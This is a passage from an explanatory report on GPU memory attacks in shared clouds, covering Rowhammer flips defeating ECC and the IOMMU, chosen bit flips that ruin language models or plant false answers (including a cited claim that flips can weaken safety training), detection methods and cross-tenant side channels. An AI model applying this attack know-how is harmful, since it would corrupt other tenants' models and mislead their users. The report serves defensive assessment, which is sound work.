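Uncorrectable errors mainly threaten availability. On these cards, each one ends every program on the GPU and forces a reset. Lin and colleagues caused about one an hour (TechRadar reports one every two hours). If each reset took 18 minutes, an average from earlier research on cloud servers, the server would be down for almost a quarter of the time. The card also retires any row with an uncorrectable error, but it has only eight spare rows per bank. Causing nine errors in one bank took less than 18 hours, and the card then flagged itself as defective.

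The same errors can also threaten integrity. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs after it detects an uncorrectable error, and until then they can keep using the corrupted data. The researchers judged 26 of the 94 errors suitable for a takeover and gained root access to the host within that time, but only with the IOMMU off. GPUBreach's method, which works with the IOMMU on, takes longer than 10 milliseconds.

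The silent error had no such time limit, because the GPU registered the data as repaired and kept running. The researchers used it to gain root access even though both ECC and the IOMMU were on. This is the most serious result in the paper, but it depends on one weak spot in one card. It shows that the two protections can fail together, but provides little evidence of how often they would.

Such spots may not be very rare. The four banks make up about half a gigabyte of the card's 48 GB, so if the rest of the memory is similar, the card has around a hundred such spots. Searching all of it would take about a year at a day per bank. The estimate of a hundred is based on a single event and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and Hu and colleagues' results show that other cards of the same model may be much more or less vulnerable.

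ECC also made the attack much slower. With ECC on, the researchers needed about four days to find usable errors without triggering the card's own defences, then less than two minutes to complete the takeover. An attacker who rents a card for a few hours would probably fail, but one who keeps the same card for a week would have enough time.

In the takeovers with ECC on, the researchers assumed that the attacker was the GPU's only user, which makes the memory layout predictable. They did not show a tenant altering a neighbour's model on a shared GPU with ECC on. The takeovers do endanger anyone who shares the host's operating system with the attacker, even if they use a different GPU or none.

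Lin and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and also to Google, Microsoft and AWS. They planned to release their code on 15 November, but there appears to be no public confirmation that they did. The code for GPUBreach is already public.

### Which GPUs are vulnerable?

Researchers have confirmed bit flips on only five cards, all from NVIDIA's Ampere generation: the RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on the RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and workstation cards of the newer Ada generation, and found no flips.

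Two of those results matter for cloud customers, because Azure rents out fractions of the A10 and AWS rents out fractions of the L4. The A10 has GDDR6 memory and belongs to the same chip family as the A6000, so neither memory type nor GPU generation is enough to predict whether a card is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues suggest that the resistant cards may have different defences inside their memory chips, or may not be vulnerable at all.

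The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones, because the researchers tested about 1 GB of memory on each of these cards, using patterns they had developed for other cards. A method that fails may also succeed after more work. In little more than a year, the published rate on the A6000 rose from 16 bit flips per gigabyte to more than 100,000.

The A30 is the only HBM card that Lin and colleagues list, and it had no flips. They argue that an attacker could still take over the A100, which also has HBM, if triple flips occurred, because its ECC is of the same kind as the A6000's. None of the five teams has produced even a single flip on an A100.

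Some evidence suggests that HBM can fail in this way. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips mounted on test boards flipped after about 20,000 activations, about twice the threshold that Hu and colleagues measured for GDDR6. But a test board gives researchers direct control over the memory, while a program on a GPU has to get past the caches, the memory controller and the chip's own defences.

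Newer memory also has ECC inside the chips themselves. *GPU Memory Exploits*, by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, says this would probably hide single flips in H100 GPUs. GDDR7, the memory in the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell that Google rents out in fractions, supports it too, but none of the five studies reports a test of GDDR7. This protection may not be enough either, because researchers have already defeated ECC inside DDR5 chips on ordinary computers by causing several flips at once.

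### Does the form of sharing matter?

The evidence that a co-tenant can change the contents of GPU memory is strongest for tenants who take turns on one GPU, either in containers or as ordinary users of the same host. In these setups, an attacker can damage another tenant's data directly or take over the host first. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues expect their attack to also work under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service.

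The attack, as published, does not work when several virtual GPUs take turns on a card, because such setups lack a feature it relies on, which lets the GPU and the host share one set of addresses. This gives some protection to customers who rent a fraction of an A10 or L4. But the virtual GPUs still store their data on the same chips, and a simpler attack like GPUHammer needs only that the attacker's rows lie next to the victim's. None of the five teams tested whether this can happen between virtual GPUs.

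Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) should offer more protection, because its partitions have separate memory controllers, which ought to keep one tenant's memory rows away from another's. But Lin and colleagues list MIG's effect on their attack as unknown, because MIG is mostly a feature of cards with HBM, and they had no bit flips on those cards to test it with.

The five papers also report no escape from a virtual machine (VM). In a VM with a whole GPU, the tenant already controls the driver and the operating system that GPUBreach takes over. A correctly configured IOMMU should prevent the GPU from accessing any other VM's memory. The reported takeovers therefore matter most for neoclouds and companies that separate users only with containers, and less for the major clouds' standard GPU VMs.

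### NVIDIA's second notice and the cost of ECC

The Next Web reports that NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarised it for the operators of its machines. NVIDIA still recommends ECC on every card that supports it, but no longer presents it as a complete solution. It also tells customers to turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how they share GPUs. It recommends data-centre products for "higher-assurance environments".

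That last recommendation fits the evidence so far, since all the confirmed cards are workstation or desktop models. The evidence only partly supports the advice about the IOMMU. According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. An IOMMU does block the attacks that use uncorrectable errors, but GPUBreach and GPUThor's silent-error attack both bypassed it. It will not stop every takeover until the driver also checks data from the GPU before using it.

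On an A6000, ECC takes up 3 GB of the 48 GB of memory, and Hu and colleagues report a slowdown of 3% to 10%. These losses are small compared with what an operator saves by sharing GPUs, but before 2025, someone using a whole workstation card alone had little reason to accept them.

Many cards therefore run without ECC, including the A6000 and A4000 cards that the GPUBreach team found at two cloud providers. In the GPUThor tests, the provider of the A4000, A4500 and A5000 did not let customers turn ECC on. Lin and colleagues noted in 2025 that AWS and Google Cloud let customers turn it off inside their VMs. A customer who turns ECC off takes the risk for all its clients if it divides the GPU among them, and only for itself if it uses the GPU alone.

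Operators of affected cards should still turn ECC on. It stops the first four attacks and slows the fifth from a minute to several days of hammering, which causes many recorded errors. A tenant on a shared card usually cannot change the setting and has to ask the operator.

### Remedies in the memory itself

ECC deals with bit flips after they happen. A more thorough remedy is to refresh rows before their bits flip, and the most exact way to do that is per-row activation counting. The memory chip counts each row's activations, and when a row reaches a set limit, the chip makes the memory controller pause so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows. Because this method counts every row, whereas target row refresh tracks only the rows it selects, an attacker cannot evade it by activating decoy rows.

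The pause uses a command called refresh management, which gives a chip extra time for refreshes when a program is activating rows heavily. The GDDR6 standard includes this command, but products may not use it. Hu and colleagues point out that DDR5 memory also supports it, but the processors that researchers have examined never issue it. Some chips with GDDR6X memory do appear to use it, which is one possible reason GPUThor failed on the RTX 4090.

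GPUs could also use stronger error-correcting codes, such as Chipkill, which IBM developed for servers in the 1990s. Chipkill can correct several wrong bits at once, but it uses more memory and reduces speed further. Another option is to store a cryptographic check value with each page-table entry and refuse to use an entry that does not match. That would stop the takeovers, but it would not protect a tenant's weights unless the check covered them as well. Researchers designed most of these defences for ordinary processors, and Lin and colleagues write in *GPUThor* that their overhead on GPUs remains unexplored.

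In the meantime, NVIDIA could change the driver to keep page tables physically apart from users' data or place them unpredictably. Either change would make the tables much harder to hit with a bit flip, but GPUHammer's original attack on a neighbour's weights would still be possible because the weak cells would remain. NVIDIA acknowledged in its August notice that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

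## What does altered memory do to a model, and who would notice?

Most single bit flips barely affect a model, but a few can ruin it. The effect depends on which bit flips and how strongly the model relies on the weight containing it.

### One weight in 16 bits

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base two. In the FP16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the fraction:

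value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the highest exponent bit flips, 01110 becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) use this example in *SBFA*. The formula also gives the result of any other flip.

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
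| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| One of the other four exponent bits | 0.002, 0.031, 0.125 or 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |

Fifteen of the 16 possible flips leave the weight between −0.5 and 1. A layer of a language model adds up hundreds or thousands of products of weights and inputs, so a change of this size usually has little effect on the sum. The remaining flip changes the weight to 32,768, which is large enough to outweigh everything else in the sum.

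BF16, a common format for language models, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Values that large often make the computation fail with an error. The 8-bit format INT8 has no exponent. It stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and multiplies them by a shared scale, so a single flip can move a weight by at most half the range.

The damage from an error in a weight also depends on the input that the weight multiplies. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that a single input channel in one layer of OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, reaches values of about 6, while the channels around it mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. The same error in a weight does about 30 times as much damage on that channel as on its neighbors.

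Liu and Chen measured damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. In an INT8 copy of Llama-2-7B, they found one bit that, when flipped, raises perplexity from 5 to about 22,000. The bit is part of a weight that multiplies the most active channel in its layer.

### Random flips

Liu and Chen also flipped random bits in OPT-125M's INT8 weights, at a rate of 3 in every 10,000. In 26 of 500 trials, perplexity rose from its normal 25 to more than 100, which they count as catastrophic failure. Perplexity reached 6,442 in the worst trial but stayed close to normal in most.

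Larger models differed widely in how often they failed at the same error rate. In 1,000 trials each, with more than 15 million bits flipped per trial, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3.4% of the time and Llama-2-7B 0.1%. Liu and Chen traced representative failures in OPT-125M to single bits. If every failure has a single-bit cause, Qwen2.5-7B has about 115 critical bits and Llama-2-7B about three, out of some 52 billion in each. A single random flip would then have about a one in 450 million chance of ruining the Qwen model.

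The test also had more bit flips per gigabyte than any known attack on GPU memory. The most vulnerable card in the GPUThor experiments, with ECC off, had about a seventh as many.

Random bit flips are more dangerous in 16-bit floating point because one in 16 hits the highest exponent bit, the same bit the damaging flips in GPUHammer hit.

### Chosen flips

An attacker who knows the weights can look for the critical bits instead of waiting to hit one by chance. Guo and colleagues did this for seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In BF16, flipping one chosen bit reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Before the flip, the models scored 53% to 77%, and random guessing would score 25%. Each model had between 8 and 53 bits that could individually lower its accuracy below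 that level.

INT8 gave some protection. When the researchers changed only the INT8 weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and Gemma3-12B needed at least five. They measured accuracy on only 100 questions at a time and reported the best of three runs, but a fall to zero is too large for these limitations to matter.

The altered weights all stayed within the normal range for their layer. Software that looks for implausibly large weights would therefore miss the change, but anyone using the model would see that it had stopped working.

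A model that gives one wrong answer and otherwise works is harder to catch. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) chose bit flips that changed the answers to two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. This took 3 to 14 flips in each of three models. After four flips, an INT8 copy of Qwen3-8B answered William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo, but still scored 81% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0% after the one-bit SBFA attack.

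Plausible falsehoods took fewer bit flips than absurd ones. In BF16, making Qwen3-8B name an unrelated person and an invented mountain took 32 flips. The model then scored 52% on reading comprehension, compared with 76% after the flips that produced the plausible answers. The experiment covered only two questions, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could change, for example, a model's advice on drug doses.

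Chosen flips can also weaken a model's safety training, according to earlier research that Guo and colleagues cite.

### Could an attacker flip the right bit?

The SBFA and TFL studies both assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and can flip the bits it chooses. The first assumption holds for open-weight models but is less likely to hold for a company's private model or one that a hospital has trained further on its own data. Keeping the weights secret may not be enough, however, since *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) presents an attack that does not need their values.

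The second assumption is harder to meet. The same paper explains that only a sparse set of memory cells can flip, and that their positions and flip directions vary between devices. On the RTX A6000 that Lin and colleagues tested, with ECC off, about one bit in 75,000 flipped. Guo and colleagues found 52 critical bits in the BF16 version of Llama 3.1 8B. If the model sat at a random place in that card's memory, the chance that any of the 52 lay on a cell that can flip would be about one in 1,400. A targeted attack might need three particular bits to lie on such cells at once, which would be practically impossible by luck. The attacker would have to control where the system places the weights.

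The SBFA paper reports no physical flips. The TFL researchers physically flipped bits in the DDR3 host memory of an old desktop computer, where they found 5.5 million weak bits, and in one DDR4 module. Neither study shows a physical flip of a chosen bit in a language model's weights on a GPU.

These limits do not protect a model from an attacker who has taken over the GPU's page tables, as in GPUBreach, because that attacker no longer depends on weak memory cells near the weights.

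### Accidental corruption in large fleets

Hardware also corrupts data without any attacker. For *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They confirmed 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a job with 10,000 GPUs. Other companies report similar rates. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused 1.4% of the failures, which is also about one incident every eight days. Google reports an event every one to two weeks in clusters of its own accelerators. Meta also reports that about one device in a thousand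 is faulty, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, but that figure counts devices, not incidents over time.

At the ByteDance rate, someone renting a single GPU would see one incident in about 220 years. But the errors come from a small number of defective chips, and a tenant who gets one of those chips could see errors repeatedly. A chip with a good record can also develop a fault later. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that 40% of the faults appeared around a year after deployment.

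Rowhammer flips bits in memory, but most of these faults at ByteDance were in the circuits that do the arithmetic, so the stored weights were correct and the calculation went wrong. In simulations for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), most of the bit-flip errors that reached a GPU's results changed more than one bit.

During training, one wrong value can affect every later step. When a finished model answers questions, a brief arithmetic fault may spoil only one reply, though it could be an important one. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), one flipped bit in an intermediate sum changed the text of 85% of a medical model's otherwise correct answers. A reworded answer can still be medically correct, so the share of harmful answers may be lower.

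### Error counters

The warning with the least overhead comes from the GPU's counters of memory errors that ECC has repaired or detected. Reading them takes almost no resources beyond those needed to run ECC. They are a good alarm for hammering, since the GPUThor attack caused 94 uncorrectable errors for the one error that got past ECC.

ECC error counters are a poor test of whether a model is intact. When three bits flip, the GPU treats the error as successfully repaired, so the counters would show at most one more corrected error. ECC also doesn't detect changes that an attacker makes through altered page tables, because the memory handles them as ordinary writes.

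Arithmetic faults don't show up in the counters either. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between ECC error counts and silent errors on their defective GPUs, and temperatures and clock speeds also looked normal. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose high-bandwidth memory flipped one bit of a stored value. ECC should have repaired the error but wasn't triggered.

### Checksums of the weights

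An operator can compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the weights, when it loads a model, then recompute it later and compare the two. A cryptographic checksum would reveal any changed weight, but not altered code, such as the changed instruction in GPUBreach, or an error in the conversation stored in the KV cache. The comparison also has to run on a machine that the attacker doesn't control, since someone with root access could fake the result.

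Checking the weights before every use slows a model, especially when it is generating text. Liu and Chen tested RADAR, an existing method that keeps a two-bit signature for each group of 512 weights, on an NVIDIA H200. It slowed prompt processing by 2% to 5%, but it more than doubled the time to generate each word with the two largest models they timed. Generating a word takes little arithmetic for each weight the GPU reads, so reading all the weights again adds a lot of time.

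Checking added about 44 milliseconds per step with Qwen2.5-7B, so a check once a minute would take less than 0.1% of the GPU's time. However, the model could give altered answers for up to a minute before anyone knew. RADAR's short signatures are also easy to defeat, because a second flip in the same group can cancel the effect of the first. Longer cryptographic checksums prevent this but take more computation.

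### Tests with known answers

An operator can test a model by sending it a fixed input and comparing the result with one recorded earlier. The test runs the whole model, so it can reveal altered code and faulty arithmetic as well as altered weights. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a system called LM-Fix that works this way and increases memory use by up to 5%. Karamat, Saif and Chamon point out that one fixed input may not exercise every part of the model, that the method misses bit flips with little effect, and that an attacker who knows the input can work around it.

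Most tests that compare only the model's answers would miss the TFL attack unless they included one of the two targeted questions. Comparing the model's raw output numbers would probably catch it, because the researchers changed only the last layer in their main experiments, and that layer's weights directly affect the scores of possible next words for nearly any input.

Operators also run such tests on the hardware itself. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance (Meta, 2025). It reported that short tests run alongside normal work found 70% of its data corruptions within 15 days, and that only longer tests on idle machines found the rest (Meta, 2022).

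These tests miss many faulty GPUs, because a fault may appear only with particular calculations and values. The standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, the vendor's diagnostic tests took hours and caught two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed screening before they entered service, so the comparison included only hard-to-find faults.

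### Repeated computation

If a GPU does the same calculation twice and gets different results, at least one must be wrong. Running everything twice would double the computation, so practical systems repeat only the calculations whose results look suspicious.

One common check compares two sums. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs (1, 2) by a table of weights with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The outputs are 13 and 16, which add up to 29. The GPU can get the same total from the row sums, 7 and 11, because 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 = 29. If a fault turns the 16 into 48, the outputs add up to 61 instead, and the mismatch reveals the error.

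Now suppose the arithmetic is correct but the weight 6 has become 22 in memory. The outputs are again 13 and 48, but the second row now sums to 27, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 27 is also 61, so the check passes. It would fail if the operator had computed the row sums from clean weights and stored them safely. Repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal the change either, since both runs read the same altered weight.

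Rounding makes these checks harder. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that the rounding in BF16 results hides the errors a checksum is meant to reveal. Lei and colleagues avoided this by computing the sums in 32-bit precision, which let them detect errors about 10,000 times smaller. Whole-number arithmetic has no rounding, and *Syndrome Decoding* calls detection there "nearly free". *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) examines a simpler test, which checks whether the size of a result is mathematically possible.

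Lei and colleagues combined such sums with calculations that training already performs twice. Their system repeated suspicious calculations while GPUs were idle and slowed production training by only 0.86%. In a separate trial, it detected all eight faulty machines. This approach has less built-in repetition to use when a model only answers questions.

Small errors are still hard to catch. The checks in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71% of the faults injected into Llama 3.2-1B, but 43% of faults that changed only ten values. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 training steps.

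Noor and colleagues describe a system that recomputes part of a deployed model's reply when it detects an anomaly. It suppresses up to 95% of silent errors with an average overhead of 4%. This works for brief faults, but a retry with an altered weight would produce the same error.

### Checking from outside

A more independent check is to send some of the same requests to a trusted copy of the model on other hardware and compare the replies. This can reveal anything that changes a reply, including altered code or someone rewriting the reply on the network. Attestation verifies the hardware, firmware and settings in use but doesn't check each reply.

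The extra computing needed depends on how many requests the operator repeats. If it repeats a random 1% of them, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered replies, but only a 1% chance if a single reply was altered. Outside checks are therefore much more likely to find a ruined model than a change that affects one rare question. Repeating every request roughly doubles the computing needed, which may be acceptable for a small medical model or safety filter.

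Exact comparison also requires both copies to calculate in the same order, because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms. Zheng and colleagues enforced a fixed order in training, which changed its speed by less than 0.01%. Recording a fingerprint after every operation, to find exactly where two runs diverged, made training almost eight times slower. They used coarser checks first, and cut the time needed to find a faulty GPU from days to less than an hour.

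| Check | Altered weight | Altered GPU code | Arithmetic fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error counters | Only if ECC detects a bit flip | Only if ECC detects a bit flip | No |
| Cryptographic checksum of weights | Yes, at the next check | No | No |
| Known-answer test | If it affects the test input | If it affects the test input | If it occurs during the test |
| Repeating a calculation on the same GPU | No | No | Usually |
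| Comparison with a trusted copy | If it affects a repeated request | If it affects a repeated request | If it affects a repeated request |

### Repairing or hardening a model

The simplest repair is to reload the weights from a clean copy. Karamat and colleagues point out that this can be slow for a large model and that the stored copy may also be damaged. Reloading also leaves the cause in place, so a faulty GPU or a hostile neighbour could corrupt the weights again. A model of a few gigabytes is quick enough to reload regularly, even without an alarm, which limits how long an undetected change can last.

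BitFlipScope tries to avoid a full reload by finding the damaged part of the model. When a clean copy is available, it compares the two models' internal values block by block, then searches only the block where they diverge. This reduces comparisons by about 99% in a typical case. Replacing the damaged weights restored full accuracy in every test.

When there is no clean copy of the model to compare against, BitFlipScope slightly strengthens and weakens each block in turn and looks for one with an unusual effect on the model's errors. It found the right block in all eight single-fault tests on two Llama models, using up to 256 runs for the smaller model. Switching off the damaged block raised the smaller model's MMLU accuracy from 3% to 51%, compared with 61% before the damage. The repaired model is weaker than the one its owner tested, which is a serious drawback in medicine. Karamat and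 colleagues used flips chosen to cause severe damage, and the method might miss a change that affects only one or two answers.

Rotated Robustness tries to make bit flips less harmful. It mixes the model's input channels so that no single channel carries unusually large values, and adjusts the weights to keep the result the same apart from rounding. Liu and Chen saw no catastrophic failures in 1,000 random-flip trials on each of four protected models. When the flips were deliberately chosen, unprotected models failed after 2 to 18 flips, while protected ones withstood at least 78.

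The protection slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% and word generation by up to 10%. It covers only the main weight tables, not the scales that INT8 weights depend on, and it does not alert the operator to changes. Liu and Chen tested it against flips that degrade the whole model, so its effect on a targeted attack like TFL is unknown. QuaRot, a similar method designed to compress models, also prevented every random failure, so an operator that uses it for compression may already have much of the same protection.

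## What can a co-tenant learn from a shared GPU?

A tenant that cannot change a neighbour's model may still learn something about it. Researchers have shown that an ordinary program can learn which model a neighbour is running, and sometimes how long its replies are, even across the partitions of Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). None of the attacks on MIG, virtual GPUs or time-slicing described below read or changed a neighbour's weights or prompts.

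Information can leak in two ways. The simpler is through leftover data, because memory keeps its contents after a program ends. If nothing clears it, the next program may be able to read them. The attacker gets actual data, but the obvious remedy is to clear the memory.

A side channel gives the attacker only indirect evidence. Suppose the attacker's program shares a cache, a small, fast store of recently used data, with another program. When the other program fills the cache, it pushes out the attacker's data, and the attacker's next reads take longer. The attacker can't see what the other program was doing, but can tell that it was busy. The same thing happens in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations so that the GPU doesn't have to look them up in the page tables each time. When programs take turns on a GPU, the length of the wait also gives evidence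 of the other program's activity.

One slow read reveals very little, so an attacker takes thousands of measurements and compares them with recordings of known models, usually with a small neural network. The attacker can therefore only recognise a model it has recorded before.

A covert channel uses the same shared parts, but a program on the victim's side causes the delays on purpose, in a pattern that encodes data. The channel therefore works only if the attacker has a hostile program inside the victim's partition.

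### Data left in memory

The best-known case of leftover data is LeftoverLocals, which Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits published in January 2024. They found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear their local memory between programs. Local memory is a small working store inside each computing unit. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a graphics card for desktop computers, about 181 MB leaked for each question to a language model with 7 billion weights, which was enough to reconstruct the model's reply.

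The vendors' fixes were uneven. Apple fixed its newer A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 laptop that the researchers retested still leaked. Qualcomm issued a firmware patch for some devices, and Imagination fixed its driver software. AMD planned a mode that clears the memory between programs and stops them from running side by side, but administrators would have to turn it on.

NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected. MIG should also block this kind of leak between neighbours, because each partition has its own computing units. A leak could still occur if a new tenant took over a partition that nobody had cleared.

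### Does MIG keep its promise?

NVIDIA says each MIG partition has a separate path through the GPU's entire memory system. Researchers have since found several parts the partitions still share.

In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that all partitions of an A30 or A100 share the same last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Using their own accounts, they tested a covert channel on Puzl, a commercial cloud that rented out partitions of an A100. The channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. When the victim was training a neural network, the speed fell to about 25 kilobits per second.

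At 31 kilobits per second, the covert channel could send a 256-bit cryptographic key in about a hundredth of a second, but 8 GB of model weights would take more than three weeks. The sender could be a tampered machine-learning library that the victim installed. Such a library could usually send the data over the internet instead, so the covert channel matters most to an owner who has cut the model off from the network.

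Zhang and colleagues also tried the shared TLB as a side channel, which needs no help from the victim. They could tell with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using to train a model. The result is preliminary, and the name of a framework isn't very sensitive information. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA says its next generation, Hopper, mitigates the TLB side channel.

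The second shared part is the PCIe link between the GPU and its host. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Veiled Pathways* (2024), divided an A100 into seven partitions and found that data transfers to one partition slowed as more of the others copied data. From the traffic on this link, they identified with 93.75% accuracy which of 12 language models a neighbour was running.

The victim in that test kept some of its weights in host memory and moved them to the GPU as needed, which created a lot of traffic on the link between the two. A model that fits in its partition hardly uses the link after loading, so the attack would be much harder. Gu and colleagues also note that MIG is not guaranteed to protect this link. Miao and colleagues demonstrated several other channels, through the GPU's video engines and memory speed, but only under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which separates tenants much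 less strongly than MIG.

The cache is a stronger test of MIG's isolation, because MIG is designed to divide it. Gu and colleagues confirmed that on an H100, one partition's ordinary reads and writes don't push another's data out of the cache. However, certain operations that keep memory accesses in order affect every partition, and the GPU performs them whenever a program starts a new piece of work. GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older language model, starts about 19,000 pieces of work while answering a single prompt. The timing of these starts differs from model to model, and a program in another partition can detect it through slight delays in its own reads.

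Gu and colleagues used three-second recordings to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 94%. The F1 score combines the share of the attacker's identifications that are correct with the share of each model's runs that the attacker recognises. Random guessing would score about 5%.

They could also count the tokens, or word fragments, in GPT-Neo's replies. For replies of 30 to 100 tokens, their count was exact 97.4% of the time. The lengths of a prompt and its reply can hint at the task, since a long prompt with a short reply is often a request for a summary.

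This precision depends on the model processing one request at a time. If it processes several together, the attacker sees a set of lengths but can't match them to prompts. The attacker and victim were also the only tenants on the GPU in these tests. With one or two other programs running, the related covert channel lost between 17% and 51% of its capacity.

The side channel also worked on the H200, but on the older A30 and A100 only the covert channel worked. Gu and colleagues tested NVIDIA drivers released over almost a year and found that the driver version made no difference.

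### Which boundary does PAGE404 break?

*PAGE404*, from October 2026, concerns the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU and an Arm-based host processor in one module. The GPU can read host memory directly, and 256 hardware counters track these reads. If the GPU reads some data often, the driver moves that data into GPU memory to speed up later reads. All MIG partitions share the counters and the driver.

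The attack crosses the boundary between MIG partitions whose tenants run in containers on the same host. The researchers did not demonstrate an attack between VMs. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software would give each tenant its own guest driver, but it does not support Arm processors, so a private partition inside a container is the strongest separation tenants can get on one of these GPUs.

The attacker infers what a neighbour is doing by measuring how long the module takes to move the attacker's own data, or by checking whether the data moves at all. The attack doesn't read or alter the neighbour's weights, prompts or outputs. It can delay the movement of a neighbour's data by interfering with the shared counters, but this slows the neighbour without changing its results.

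The researchers trained a classifier that identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running about 94% of the time when they trained and tested it on the same provider's machine. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained it on a machine from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on one from Lambda, a commercial provider. The lower figure is probably closer to what a real attacker would achieve, since an attacker may not be able to make training recordings on an identical machine. The researchers also estimated how many tokens Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

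A co-tenant can also learn what the host processor is doing, because the driver sometimes has to wait for the processor to finish changing its own memory records. A tenant with a GPU partition could use these delays to identify 25 test programs on the processor with 89% accuracy, even when the victim wasn't using the GPU.

### Virtual GPUs and time-slicing

Jin, Guo and Zhang tested virtual GPUs in separate VMs on an A10, the card Azure uses for its fractional VMs (*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, 2026). The VMs took turns on the chip, but the TLB kept traces of each turn. The attacker controlled only its own VM and did not need a flaw in the provider's software.

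The researchers tried to identify which of 100 websites a neighbour had open on a virtual desktop, and succeeded 91% of the time. They also located hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2. Neither test involved an AI model, so there is no direct measurement of how well the method would identify one. The method would probably work to some degree, because Zhang and colleagues recognised machine-learning frameworks through the same kind of buffer.

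Jin and colleagues also recorded samples of the signal on commercial clouds. They argue that the attack would face less noise there than similar attacks on ordinary processors, because fewer tenants share each GPU.

Time-slicing without VMs gives an attacker an even simpler signal to measure, the length of its neighbour's turns on the GPU. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), found that a program's turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds on three GeForce cards and ends sooner if the program has less to do. By measuring a neighbour's turns, they identified which of 20 image-recognition designs it was training, with an average F1 score of 94%.

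They call this "model recovery", but the attack recovers only the name of a design on the attacker's list, such as ResNet-50, and not the weights. Noise from other running programs lowered the average score to 74%. In the worst case, when the number of those programs had changed since the attacker made its recordings, the score was about 50%. The researchers ran all the tests on their own desktop cards, so the results show that time-slicing can leak this information but not how well the attack would work in a cloud.

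| What leaks | GPU | Boundary | Fastest covert channel | NVIDIA's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared TLB (2023) | A30, A100 | MIG | 31 kilobits per second | Opened a ticket in 2022 but sent no update before publication |
| Host link (2024) | A100 | MIG | 6.8 kilobits per second | Acknowledged receipt |
| Cache timing (2026) | H100, H200 | MIG | 1.6 kilobits per second | Gave no plan for Hopper; said Blackwell isolates partitions better |
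| Data movement (PAGE404, 2026) | GH200 | MIG, with containers | 15.5 kilobits per second | Does not consider it a security issue |
| TLB between turns (2026) | A10 | Virtual GPUs in separate VMs | Not tested | Not a bug; promised better TLB isolation in newer GPUs |
| Length of turns (2026) | RTX 2080 Ti, 3080, 4090 | Time-slicing | Not tested | Recommends MIG and confidential computing for sensitive work |

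NVIDIA has mostly left these leaks unfixed on existing chips and improved the separation in later ones. It described the PAGE404 leak as coarse-grained, which is fair, and added that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink.

AMD's MI300X has a feature similar to MIG. Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPU to test but told the company about their findings. AMD said it would advise customers to keep following its existing guidance on side channels.

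As far as these studies show, MIG and virtual GPUs keep a neighbour from reading a tenant's data, but they don't hide what the tenant is doing. NVIDIA's claim that MIG isolates the entire memory system is too strong. Its recommendation of MIG over time-slicing is still reasonable, because a tenant can't see the length of a neighbour's turns from another partition.

### Users of one model server

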